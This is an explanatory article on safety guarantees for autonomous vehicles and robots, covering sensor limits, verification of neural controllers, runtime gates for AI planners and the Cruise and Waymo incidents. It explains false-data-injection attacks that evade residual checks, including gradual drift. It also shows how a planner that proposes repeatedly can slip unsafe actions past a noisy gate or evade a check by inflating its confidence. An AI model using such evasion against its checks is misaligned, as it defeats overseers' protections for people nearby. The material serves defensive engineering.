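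A camera that labels the surface "certainly dry" on 11% of dry roads and 1% of damp ones reaches this limit exactly if the gate approves the action whenever the label appears. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and another camera with the same δ may fall far below it. If a camera detects a shiny surface on 30% of damp roads and 20% of dry ones, δ is again 0.1, but a shiny or dull surface is only weak evidence of whether the road is damp. To keep the risk at 1%, the gate has to reject nearly everything, and it approves the action on only about 1.1% of dry roads.

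### Why more data may not help

Collecting more readings helps if the two states produce at least slightly different ones. Suppose the first camera takes ten pictures whose errors are independent, and the gate approves "drive on" if at least two of them carry the label "certainly dry". On damp roads this happens about 0.4% of the time, and on dry roads about 30%. The gate has become both safer and more useful. (Ten pictures taken within one second would probably share the same reflections and the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.)

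If the states produce identical readings, repetition adds nothing. A thousand speed readings from a steady drive on a dry road have the same probabilities as a thousand from a damp road, so δ remains zero. Wan and colleagues give a formula for a standard case, in which each reading is a linear function of the state plus independent Gaussian noise. After T readings,

δ ≤ (√T/2) × s,

where s is the largest difference between the average readings in the two states, in units of the noise. If s = 0.02, a hundred readings can raise δ to at most 0.1. If s = 0, the limit is zero for every T.

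The vehicle could obtain a different kind of data by testing its brakes. With a speed sensor accurate to 0.5 m/s, each measured change in speed is accurate to 1 m/s. Full braking reduces the speed by 5 m/s every second on the dry road and by 4 m/s on the damp one, so the measurements can't reliably distinguish the two roads until the vehicle has braked for two seconds. By then it has travelled 30 m or more. The test is useful earlier in the journey, if the grip stays the same until the obstacle appears.

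Under the theorem, a vehicle with limited sensors can still be safe. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to proceed without telling the states apart. Engineers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for instance by using the vehicle only in a hall whose floor is always dry. The gate can approve only actions that are safe in both states, which here means treating every road as damp. If no proposed action is safe in both, the fallback takes over. Each option either restricts where the vehicle can operate or makes it more cautious.

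As Wan and colleagues acknowledge, control theorists had already established that a supervisor cannot make different decisions in situations that look identical to it. Their inequality also quantifies the loss from having only partial information. To apply it, engineers need a value for δ, which they have to get from a model of the sensors or from tests on both kinds of road.

### False data that fits the model

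An attacker who can alter sensor readings can make two states look identical on purpose. The best-known version of this attack comes from electricity grids, whose operators estimate the state of the network from many overlapping measurements. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) describes it for the standard linear model

z = Hx + e.

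Here x is the state, z is the list of readings and e is the measurement noise. The matrix H specifies what each sensor would read in each state without noise. Software chooses the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then examines the *residual*, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and the noise-free readings for x̂. A large residual indicates a faulty or falsified reading.

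Suppose the attacker picks any change of state c and adds a = Hc to the readings. They become

z + Hc = H(x + c) + e,

which is exactly what honest sensors with the same noise would produce if the state were x + c. The estimate shifts by c, and the residual stays the same.

Suppose a vehicle has three distance sensors, which read 42, 40 and 41 m when the true gap is 41 m. The best-fitting estimate is their average, 41 m, so the residuals (each reading minus the estimate) are 1, −1 and 0 m. If an attacker adds 10 m to every reading, the estimate rises to 51 m but the residuals don't change, and the controller will accelerate or drive on when it should brake. If the attacker can alter only the first sensor, the readings are 52, 40 and 41 m. Their average is 44.3 m and the first residual is 7.7 m, which should raise an alarm.

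The weakness remains in real alternating-current grids, which follow nonlinear equations. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that falsified readings that satisfy those equations can also pass residual tests.

Checking readings over time makes the attack harder. A sudden jump from 41 to 51 m would fail a test like the one the Schiaparelli inquiry recommended. An attacker could instead increase the error in the distance readings by 0.4 m every second. The vehicle would then appear to approach at 19.6 m/s instead of 20, a difference too small for an uncompromised speed sensor with an error of up to 0.5 m/s to detect. After 25 seconds, the distance estimate would be 10 m too high.

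### How many corrupted sensors are too many?

The attack on all three distance sensors succeeds because it leaves no honest distance reading. If an attacker controls at most s sensors, but nobody knows which ones, then without noise, software can always recover the true state if and only if the state remains *observable* after the removal of any 2s sensors. A state is observable if the remaining readings would determine it when honest.

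To see why the rule is necessary, suppose states A and B produce the same readings on all but 2s sensors, which we divide into two groups of s. If the true state is A, the attacker can make the first group read what it would read in B. If the true state is B, the attacker can make the second group read what it would read in A. In both cases, the first group's readings fit B, the second group's fit A, and the rest fit both. Because the data are identical, no program can work out which state is real.

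The rule is also sufficient, because software can find the true state by searching for one that agrees with all but at most s of the sensors. The true state always meets this condition, since at most s sensors are corrupted. If a second state also met it, both states would agree with all the sensors outside some group of 2s sensors. Under the rule, those remaining sensors determine the state, so the two states must be the same. The search can be slow, because if 5 of 20 sensors may be corrupted, there are 15,504 possible groups of five to consider.

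When all the sensors measure the same distance, the rule requires at least 2s + 1 of them to tolerate s corrupted sensors, so that at least one remains after any 2s are removed. If two sensors read 40 and 50 m, either reading could be false. Three sensors can tolerate one corrupted sensor, and five can tolerate two. Four can still tolerate only one, because tolerating two would require a sensor to remain after four are removed.

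The number of sensors matters less than what they measure. Suppose a vehicle has one sensor that measures its distance to an obstacle and ten that measure its speed. Software can work out the speed from successive distance readings, but it cannot work out the distance from speed readings alone. Without the distance sensor, the distance is not observable, so the vehicle cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor.

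The limit s is an assumption about the attacker. If three radars run the same software, one flaw may allow an attacker to control all of them, and an estimator designed for s = 1 then gives no protection. The rule also applies to accidental faults. On Schiaparelli, the radar and the estimated orientation disagreed, and the disagreement alone could not show which was wrong. The software had to choose between them, and it could have done so without another sensor by using the fact that a descending lander cannot be 3.6 km below the ground.

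## Do the guarantees hold when a learned model chooses the actions?

Engineers increasingly train controllers instead of programming them. A *neural network* turns inputs such as speed and distance into an output such as an acceleration, using a few hundred to many billions of numbers that a training program has adjusted. Nobody wrote rules for when such a controller should brake, so a proof cannot start from them.

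Engineers can still get a guarantee in two ways. They can verify the trained network by proving that its output is acceptable for every input, or they can leave it unverified and prove that a gate stops its unsafe proposals, as in a Simplex system. Verification of the network works only if it is small, and engineers have to repeat it after each retraining. A gate works for networks of any size, but it has to withstand a model that keeps proposing actions until one gets through.

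### Bounding a network's output

Many networks consist of *ReLU* neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A toy network for the braking vehicle, with speed v and gap d, needs only two:

- The first neuron outputs max(0, d − 30).
- The second outputs max(0, v − 10).
- The network's output is the first value minus three times the second.

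If the output is positive, the vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. Otherwise it brakes at 5 m/s².

A verifier can calculate the output for a range of states at once. For speeds from 20 to 21 m/s and gaps from 40 to 42 m, the first neuron outputs 10 to 12 and the second 10 to 11. The network's output is therefore between 10 − 33 = −23 and 12 − 30 = −18, so the vehicle brakes in all these states. Braking is correct because even at 20 m/s the vehicle needs a gap of about 42.8 m to accelerate safely for one more cycle.

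Larger ranges give less useful bounds. For speeds from 20 to 25 m/s and gaps from 40 to 66 m, the output can be as high as 36 − 30 = 6, so the verifier cannot rule out that the vehicle accelerates when it should brake. But that maximum occurs at a gap of 66 m and a speed of 20 m/s, where accelerating is safe. So the verifier has to split the range into smaller pieces, as reachability tools do with their starting sets.

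### From one decision to a whole drive

The braking-vehicle proof shows how the vehicle behaves, which bounds on a network's output alone do not. It covers any controller that brakes when it must, for a drive of any length. The verifier therefore only needs to show that the network chooses an action the proof allows in every state of the invariant set.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turn this idea into a general method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Before the drive, they search the invariant set for any state where the network's output would fail ModelPlex's test for control decisions, which a runtime monitor would apply during the drive. If no such state exists, their theorem proves that the model's guarantee also holds for the network, with no time limit.

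The toy network fails this check. Above 10 m/s, it makes the vehicle accelerate whenever the gap in metres is more than three times the speed in m/s, but the gap the vehicle needs grows with the square of the speed. The rule is safe up to about 28.5 m/s. At 29 m/s with a gap of 87.5 m, the vehicle could still stop, because it needs 84.1 m. But the network's output is 57.5 − 57 = 0.5, so the vehicle accelerates for one more cycle and then hits the obstacle at about 2.6 m/s, even under full braking. Test drives at 15, 20 and 25 m/s would not have shown the problem.

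Standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints, but the boundary between safe and unsafe gaps is curved. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curve conservatively with straight segments, which can cause false alarms. In a ReLU network, however, each alarm belongs to a region where the whole network reduces to one linear formula. A solver can check that formula against the original curve, so the method produces either a proof or a real violation.

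### Neural networks for collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues ran their largest test on ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Other researchers had trained neural networks to give its vertical advice, because a network can store a complex strategy more efficiently than a table. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network applies. A network verifier also covers every value between the stored points, which the earlier check of the tables by Jeannin and colleagues did not.

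Teuber and colleagues used the same regions and examined encounters with an aircraft in level flight, for altitude differences of up to 8,000 ft and 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near collision. They proved two of the eight networks safe, in about 20 minutes each. These two advise pilots whose previous instruction was "do not climb" or "do not descend". The other six were unsafe. Listing all their faults took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and produced 5,259 to 49,428 regions of bad advice.

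In one of these encounters, the network changes the advisory from climbing at 1,500 ft/min or more to descending at that rate, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Some of the other violations may be harmless, because a later advisory could still correct the mistake.

The two positive results do not cover the message "clear of conflict", so a network that fails to warn the pilot could still pass. When Teuber and colleagues sampled encounters in which the other aircraft was climbing or descending, they found bad advice from these two networks too.

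They also trained a network to steer an airship through changing winds. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

### What size of network, and for how long?

The 270-neuron networks were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. They report that other recent work on properties covering a network's whole input range reached about 100 neurons, and that comparable work on neural controllers over unlimited time reached about 30. Some verifiers handle hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they prove a much narrower property, for example that small changes to one image do not change the network's answer.

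Other tools track the network and the physical system together, one step at a time. They do not need a separate proof about the physics, but the sets of possible states they calculate grow with each step. *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch) observes that in practice this limits guarantees to "at most seconds". That is of little use for a flight that lasts hours, but it may be enough for a single emergency stop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who verified the learned controller of an emergency braking system this way, and adds that participants in the yearly ARCH-COMP competition have verified many other neural controllers.

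Verification can also identify the regions where the network gives bad advice. Mitsch suggests using these regions to retrain the network or to decide where a monitor should override it.

### Restricting what a learner may try

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. This is dangerous in a real vehicle, because the program may have to crash before it learns to avoid crashing.

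Fulton and Platzer prevent this with *Justified Speculative Control*. In each cycle, a ModelPlex test checks whether the latest motion fits the physical model used in the proof. If it does, the learner may choose only among actions that the proof allows. The braking vehicle could learn when to accelerate for the smoothest or fastest ride, but it could accelerate only while the gap was long enough. Fulton and Platzer's theorem guarantees that if the physical model is accurate, the learner never reaches an unsafe state during or after training. The proof must cover every disturbance the model allows, because even one with a 5% probability may occur during a long drive.

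If the motion does not fit the model, the learner may choose any action, because the list of safe actions is no longer justified. A refined version then rewards the learner for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the measurements. In experiments, this quickly brought the system back to states that the model covers, but no theorem guarantees this. Lifting every restriction is also debatable. On a wet road, for example, the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, but full braking may still be the best option, and an unrestricted learner might try something else.

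Another method by Fulton and Platzer starts with several proven models and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. Each new measurement can rule out some of the models. For example, a vehicle might start with three models, in which it brakes at 5, 4 or 1 m/s². At first it must assume the weakest braking, as on an icy road, and allow 200 m to stop from 20 m/s. If a gentle test of the brakes on an empty stretch rules out the two weaker models, it needs to allow only 40 m.

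This guarantee requires one of the models to be accurate for the whole drive. If the vehicle discards its model of icy roads in a valley and later reaches ice on a mountain pass, it no longer has the model it needs.

### Ten tries at a 5% test

Modern AI planners often generate many candidate actions and use the first or best one that passes a check. Wan and colleagues show that this can make a check less reliable, even if it works well on each candidate separately.

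A delivery robot might face ten gaps between shelves, all too narrow for it. A gate measures each gap the planner proposes, but its sensor is noisy, so it has a 5% chance of approving a gap that is too narrow. The planner proposes the gaps one at a time until the gate approves one. If the measurement errors are independent, the gate rejects all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the robot drives into a gap that is too narrow with probability 0.40. With 50 such gaps, that probability rises to 0.92. Any planner that proposes another gap after each rejection creates this risk, even if it was not designed to exploit the gate's errors.

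How fast the risk grows depends on how the errors are related. If one shared error affects every measurement equally, the risk stays at 5% no matter how many gaps the planner tries. If the errors never coincide, the risk is 50% after ten tries and 100% after twenty. Engineers who know only the 5% figure cannot tell which case they are in.

### Approving a whole set of actions at once

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to apply the 5% limit to the whole set of approved actions, which the gate calculates before it checks any proposal. Engineers limit the probability that this set contains *any* unsafe action to 5%, so the risk at each decision is at most 5%, however many proposals the planner makes. No weaker condition gives the same protection against every possible planner, because a hostile planner that knew the true widths would choose an unsafe gap whenever the set contained one. Its success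 rate would equal the probability that the set contains an unsafe gap.

For the ten gaps, engineers could make the test strict enough that it wrongly approves each gap at most 0.5% of the time. The chance of wrongly approving at least one of them would then be at most 5%, however the errors are related. The stricter test would also reject more gaps that are wide enough.

A range of accelerations contains infinitely many actions, so the gate cannot test them one by one. Instead, it can estimate which states the vehicle might be in and approve only actions that are safe in all of them. If the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and its true gap is almost certainly between 44 and 46 m, the gate can approve every acceleration up to 4.8 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. All of them are safe at 44 m, so they are also safe at any longer gap. The approved set can contain an unsafe action only if the true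 gap is shorter than 44 m, and further proposals do not make that more likely.

The estimate has to be right about all the relevant quantities at once. If an engineer combines 13 independent estimates, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 13 are right is 51%.

### A bound that holds for any model

The approved set protects the vehicle only if the planner cannot bypass it. Wan and colleagues therefore require the system to carry out a proposal only if it is in the set, and otherwise to hand over to the verified fallback. The planner must have no other connection to the actuators and no way to weaken the check. A rule that skipped the check when the planner reported high confidence would let a faulty planner avoid the check by always reporting high confidence.

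Under these conditions, the probability of a safety violation during a run of T decisions is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

- **Γ** is the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated range.
- **ε_t** limits the probability that the gate's calculation at decision t approves an action that is not safe throughout that range.
- **η** is the remaining risk in the safety argument made before deployment, including the argument for the fallback.

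The middle term grows with every decision, so Wan and colleagues recommend a gate that calculates the approved set with a fixed rule and no random sampling. If engineers prove that rule correct, every ε_t is zero. Then, with Γ at 0.1% and η at 0.05%, the total is 0.15% for the whole run.

The formula does not depend on the model that proposes actions, so the bound would stay the same even if someone replaced that model with an adversarial one mid-drive. A poor model only makes the fallback take over more often.

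Γ is hard to establish because it must hold whatever the model proposes. Suppose engineers measure a distance sensor's errors while a model drives at up to 15 m/s. A new model may drive at 30 m/s, where vibration makes the sensor less accurate, and the old figure for Γ would be wrong even with the same gate. Wan and colleagues warn that statistical limits calibrated on one controller's behaviour do not automatically apply to another's. Engineers can avoid this problem if they can justify an error limit from the sensor's physics.

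### Robots that follow spoken instructions

*Foundation models*, large networks trained on broad data, can now turn a camera image and a sentence into a robot's movements. They are much too large for the verification methods that worked on 270 neurons, so a gate is the more realistic option.

A gate can enforce some rules while the model generates actions. *Signal temporal logic* is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "always stay at least 1 m from the stairs". *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) presents a method that makes a robot model's actions provably satisfy such requirements without retraining the model, although the robot in this example still has to know where the stairs are.

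*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026), a review of runtime checks for physical AI systems, describes *silent failures*, in which a system acts confidently on wrong information about its surroundings and no component reports an error. In one example, a warehouse robot is told to "move to the target pallet" but does not detect an obstacle, because its map is out of date or something blocks its view. The model proposes a shortcut at 1.2 m/s. A filter for harmful instructions lets the command through, and the motor controller accepts the speed because the path looks clear on the map.

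Or calculates the clearance that the robot needs as

vτ + v²/(2b) + margin.

With a delay τ of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration b of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.95 m of clear space. If the sensors can confirm only 0.8 m, the gate should refuse the command, regardless of the model's confidence. It could instead reduce the speed to 1 m/s, at which the robot needs only 0.76 m.

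The calculation is easy once the gate has the reliable clearance of 0.8 m, but a gate that used the same outdated map as the planner would approve the shortcut. Therefore Or, who heads the technology company STATE16, argues that a gate should check both whether the proposed action is physically safe and whether the information about the surroundings is reliable enough for that action. According to the review, no single line of research yet provides all the necessary checks.

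### Why images and sentences resist specification

To prove that a vehicle stops for pedestrians, engineers would need a formal definition of "pedestrian". A condition on position is easy to define formally, since "short of the obstacle" is the inequality x ≤ m. But a camera image is a list of perhaps several million brightness values, and nobody has written a formula that separates the lists showing a pedestrian from the rest. In practice, people define "pedestrian" by labelling examples, and the network has already learned from examples like these. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer called specifying correct perception an open problem.

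Proving that small changes to an image do not alter the network's answer requires no definition, but it does not show that the answer is correct. A network would pass the test even if it classified a child as a traffic cone in the original image and in every slightly altered version.

Instructions have a similar problem, because their safety depends on the situation. "Put the kettle on the table" is harmless if the table is empty but dangerous if a toddler is reaching across it. An engineer can write a rule about hot objects and children, but cannot list in advance every circumstance that would make an ordinary request unsafe.

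Software permissions are easier to formalise than a robot's, because "may write to this folder" already has an exact meaning for a computer. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces formal methods for reasoning about changes to the permissions of long-running AI agents. It comes from NVIDIA's OpenShell Research project, which had published a note on robots a month earlier, "Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?" For a robot, even a permission as simple as "may approach the table" requires someone to define which object is the table and how close is too close.

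### Keeping tested numbers apart from proven ones

Zheng and colleagues propose placing an explicit description of the scene between the network and the rest of the system. The network converts the image into a list of objects with positions, speeds and degrees of uncertainty. Engineers can then state requirements about objects instead of pixels and prove that the planner and the gate handle every possible list correctly. The network should also be able to output "unknown", so that the planner does not treat uncertain output as fact.

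The result is a conditional guarantee that the vehicle stops in time if every obstacle within 100 m appears on the list, with its distance correct to within 1 m. A proof can establish this guarantee, but only tests can show how often the condition is true. A correctly formatted list can still be wrong, for instance if the network reports that a pedestrian in the road is on the pavement.

Zheng and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda and insist on keeping the two kinds of evidence separate. A monitor may hand control to the fallback when the network's confidence falls below some threshold, but no theorem determines that threshold, so engineers have to choose it by testing the system near its known failures. Zheng and colleagues write that the resulting thresholds "do not constitute formal guarantees".

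A single gate may contain both kinds of number. For example, it may prevent the braking vehicle from accelerating when the gap is shorter than 42.8 m or the detector's confidence is below 0.9. The 42.8 m follows from the equations of motion and holds wherever the vehicle's assumed braking, acceleration and reaction time are correct. The 0.9 comes from a particular set of test drives, so a new type of street lamp could make it wrong.

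## Is the state that was specified as safe really safe?

Every guarantee so far, from the braking proof to the gate in front of a neural network, begins with someone specifying which states count as safe, and no proof checks that choice. For the braking vehicle, safe meant "at rest, short of the obstacle", and a vehicle stopped on a level crossing with a train coming can fit that description.

Stopping can also be unsafe in more ordinary settings. Suppose the vehicle stops just past a bend, where drivers behind first see it from 60 m away. A driver travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) who reacts after one second and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 25 + 62.5 = 87.5 m to stop, and so hits the stationary vehicle at about 16.6 m/s. If the vehicle had rolled on for another 30 m, that driver could have stopped in time. But in the running example the vehicle has only 10 m to spare before its own obstacle,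 so no way of braking both avoids the obstacle and leaves the driver behind enough room to stop.

### What the rules require of a stop

The Stockholm research vehicle's supervisor aimed for a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the classification of driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. Krook describes this condition as a stopped position where the risk of harm is acceptably low. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that gets the vehicle there. At Levels 4 and 5, where nobody can count on a driver, the system must be able to perform this manoeuvre itself.

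"Acceptably low" is hard to test, and definitions have moved away from it. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, gives two versions. In January 2020 the term meant a state "in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised". In June it became a "stable, stopped condition" that serves to reduce the risk of a crash, which is close to the current wording of J3016. An inspector can check the second version with a wheel-speed sensor. However, a car stopped on a level crossing arguably meets the second version, though it plainly fails the first.

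UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, records that the version in force since January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and has added provisions on the minimal risk manoeuvre. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system must stop the car, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds and 163 m, and the car may stop in a motorway lane.

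On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules take two legal forms, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation 185, and Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes their technical requirements as the same. Both use the more modest term *mitigated risk condition*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed official explanation, under which the performance requirements set out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it must do so or what the end state must be. A car is expected to be "fully stopped with parking brake applied". The proposal's examples of end states include the nearest parking spot and the shoulder, but also the lane the car was driving in.

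Two months before the vote, SAE pointed out a gap in the reporting rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach the condition when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, which the regulation did not define, or that came into conflict with other traffic on the way. Under that wording, a car that parked across a tram line would count as a success. In another proposal, SAE asked for the guidance to make clear that every such vehicle must aim for a safe location when it leaves the operating conditions it was designed for (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026).

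For safety closure, coming to a standstill gets the vehicle into the specified state, and the parking brake keeps it there. The rules are weakest on preventing harm while the vehicle is reaching that state, which is when the best-known robotaxi accident happened.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began a pullover, a manoeuvre to leave traffic, while she was trapped between its wheels. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). California's Department of Motor Vehicles put its top speed during the pullover at 7 mph (about 3 m/s). She survived with severe injuries.

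General Motors commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found three errors: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better.

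All three are perception errors, meaning that the estimated state differed from the true one. With a correct estimate, the car would presumably have stayed where it was. But the rule that triggered the pullover was also defective, because even in a genuine side impact the person can end up under the wheels. According to Fortune, the car had detected both a person and a collision. If the specification had forbidden any movement after contact with a person until a human had confirmed where that person was, the car would have stayed still despite the faulty estimate. Correcting either error would have prevented the dragging, but not the first impact.

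A proof would not have exposed the defect in the rule. Suppose Cruise had proved that after any side impact the car comes to rest out of traffic within 30 seconds, without touching any object its software is tracking. This pullover could have satisfied the theorem's conclusion as long as the software was not tracking the woman. The model would have had no variable for a person under the car, just as a model of straight-line braking has none for a spin. The case is uncomfortable because the car had already stopped in its lane, which the definitions accept as a safe state, and then left that state for one its designers ranked higher.

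### Robotaxis that stopped and became the hazard

A rule that a car must never move after stopping would be wrong too. Mission Local (2025) reported that about a third of San Francisco lost power on Saturday 20 December 2025. The outage disabled traffic lights and mobile networks, and driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped across the city. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

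Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights and designed its cars to treat them as four-way stops, but a car can request confirmation from a remote worker in uncertain cases. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. The weak point was the confirmation step, because the requests overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond, according to Smart Cities Dive.

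Suppose 50 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they answer 100 a minute. If cars send 150 a minute, 500 requests are waiting after ten minutes. "Stop and ask" is a sensible rule for one car that needs help, but it relies on the other cars not needing help at the same time. A citywide blackout makes many cars ask at once, much as a bad batch of grease can disable two valves that were supposed to be independent.

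Proving that each car is in a safe state doesn't prove that the street is safe. One stopped car on a three-lane road leaves two lanes open, but three stopped abreast close the road, even if each is in its minimal risk condition. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of stuck robotaxis being in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

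During the blackout, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Afterwards it updated the whole fleet to cross dark intersections "more decisively", and said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The update should shorten the queue of requests for help, but it also requires the cars to make more decisions correctly without help.

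More cases followed in 2026:

- Over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, as Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported. Another car drove over a lit firework and caught fire, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.
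- In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused jams, as described by Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.
- The same week, Waymo issued a recall, in the form of a software update, because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs the traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, adds that California had already banned the cars from its freeways. One of them had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

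By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that its cars kept meeting situations for which they had no script. These incidents show that "stopped" is a poor definition of the safe set, and that each blackout or flood can expose a different omission. Determining whether robotaxis are more dangerous overall than human drivers would require comparing injury rates.

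### Systems that cannot simply stop

A car at least has a stopped state to argue about. An aircraft in flight has none, and no airborne state is safe forever, because the fuel runs out. The specification has to be about getting down. Let F be the fuel on board, r the rate at which the engines burn it and τ the flying time to the nearest usable runway. The aircraft can reach that runway with its reserve intact if

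F ≥ rτ + reserve.

The fuel condition has the same form as the stopping condition d ≥ v²/(2b). On the way to the runway, the fuel on board and the fuel required both fall at the burn rate r, so the margin stays constant. In a holding pattern, only the fuel on board falls. With 6 tonnes of fuel, a burn rate of 2.4 tonnes an hour, a runway half an hour away and a reserve of 1.2 tonnes, the margin is 3.6 tonnes, so the aircraft can circle for an hour and a half before it has to leave for the runway.

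After a nuclear reactor is shut down, its fuel continues to give off *decay heat* as unstable atoms left over from fission break down. A day later, a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 MW still produces roughly 15 MW, enough to boil away about 24 tonnes of water an hour. At Three Mile Island, the chain reaction stopped within seconds of the first fault, but the core later melted.

The safe state of such a reactor is therefore "shut down and cooled", and pumps must keep running to cool it, whereas a parked car needs only a brake that holds without power. If a pump fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the probability that it fails during 30 days of operation is about 7%. A second pump reduces the risk. A proof that the reactor stays in its safe set has to include the pumps, their power supply and their failure rates.

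Switching off a ventilator harms a patient who cannot breathe unaided. A ventilator that detects a fault in its main controller can instead fall back on a simple fixed rhythm, run on its battery and sound an alarm. If the battery lasts 30 minutes, safety is guaranteed for only that long. After that, the outcome depends on whether a nurse has come, so the specification of the final state has to include a person responding to the alarm.

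The robotaxis that ran out of charge in July are similar to these systems. A parking brake holds a car without electricity, but the car needs charge to move out of the way later.

### How can anyone test a specification?

Hazard analysis is one established method. Krook describes how the two main automotive standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, begin with it. Engineers list *hazards*, meaning behaviours that may cause harm, and combine each with every situation in which the vehicle operates. They rate each combination for severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (how likely someone else is to prevent the harm). ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as built but not well enough, such as a car that stops as designed but in the wrong place.

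To test a definition of the safe set, engineers can treat the supposedly safe state as a hazard and put it through the same procedure. For "stationary in a traffic lane", rough ratings might be:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Can others prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street at 30 km/h, clear view | Low | Frequent | Nearly always |
| Motorway at night, just past a bend | High | Rare | Often not |
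| Fire station exit during a blackout | High, for people elsewhere | Rare for one car, likelier for a stalled fleet | Not in time |

Each context then has its own safe set. In the first row, stopping in the lane is acceptable. In the second, the car should try to reach the shoulder, and in the third it must at least clear the exit. The ratings are only as good as the list of situations they are based on, and the car's design can change the ratings. Krook points out that an automated vehicle affects its own exposure, for example by following so closely that other cars cut in sharply. Similarly, a car that stops whenever it is unsure will be stationary in traffic more often than one driven by a human.

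Another test is how far the specification protects other people. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two levels of protection. *Passive safety* means that no collision occurs while the system itself is moving. *Passive friendly safety* means that the system also leaves others enough room to avoid a collision.

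Passive safety has been model-checked for a delivery robot that meets an oncoming obstacle. The robot starts braking when the gap is no longer than its own braking distance, plus the distance the obstacle could cover while the robot brakes, plus a small buffer. The braking vehicle needs 40 m and 4 s to stop from 20 m/s. If a cyclist approaches at up to 5 m/s, the vehicle must therefore brake at a gap of 40 + 4 × 5 = 60 m, ignoring the buffer. A cyclist who keeps riding at 5 m/s then hits the vehicle just as it stops, but passive safety holds because the vehicle has stopped. The friendlier property also requires leaving the cyclist room to stop. A cyclist who takes a second to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 10 m, so the vehicle must brake at 70 m.

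Both figures depend on the cyclist's assumed top speed. If the cyclist approaches at 8 m/s and the vehicle starts braking when they are 60 m apart, they collide after 2.9 seconds, while the vehicle is still moving at 5.6 m/s. Aniculaesei and colleagues therefore add a monitor that stops the robot when an obstacle is moving faster than the speed assumed in the proof. This helps only if the obstacle is still far enough away.

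The stalled Waymo cars were passively safe, and most were probably passively friendly as well, since drivers behind them had room to stop. But neither property requires a vehicle to let others through, so a car can have both and still leave an ambulance stuck in the queue behind it.

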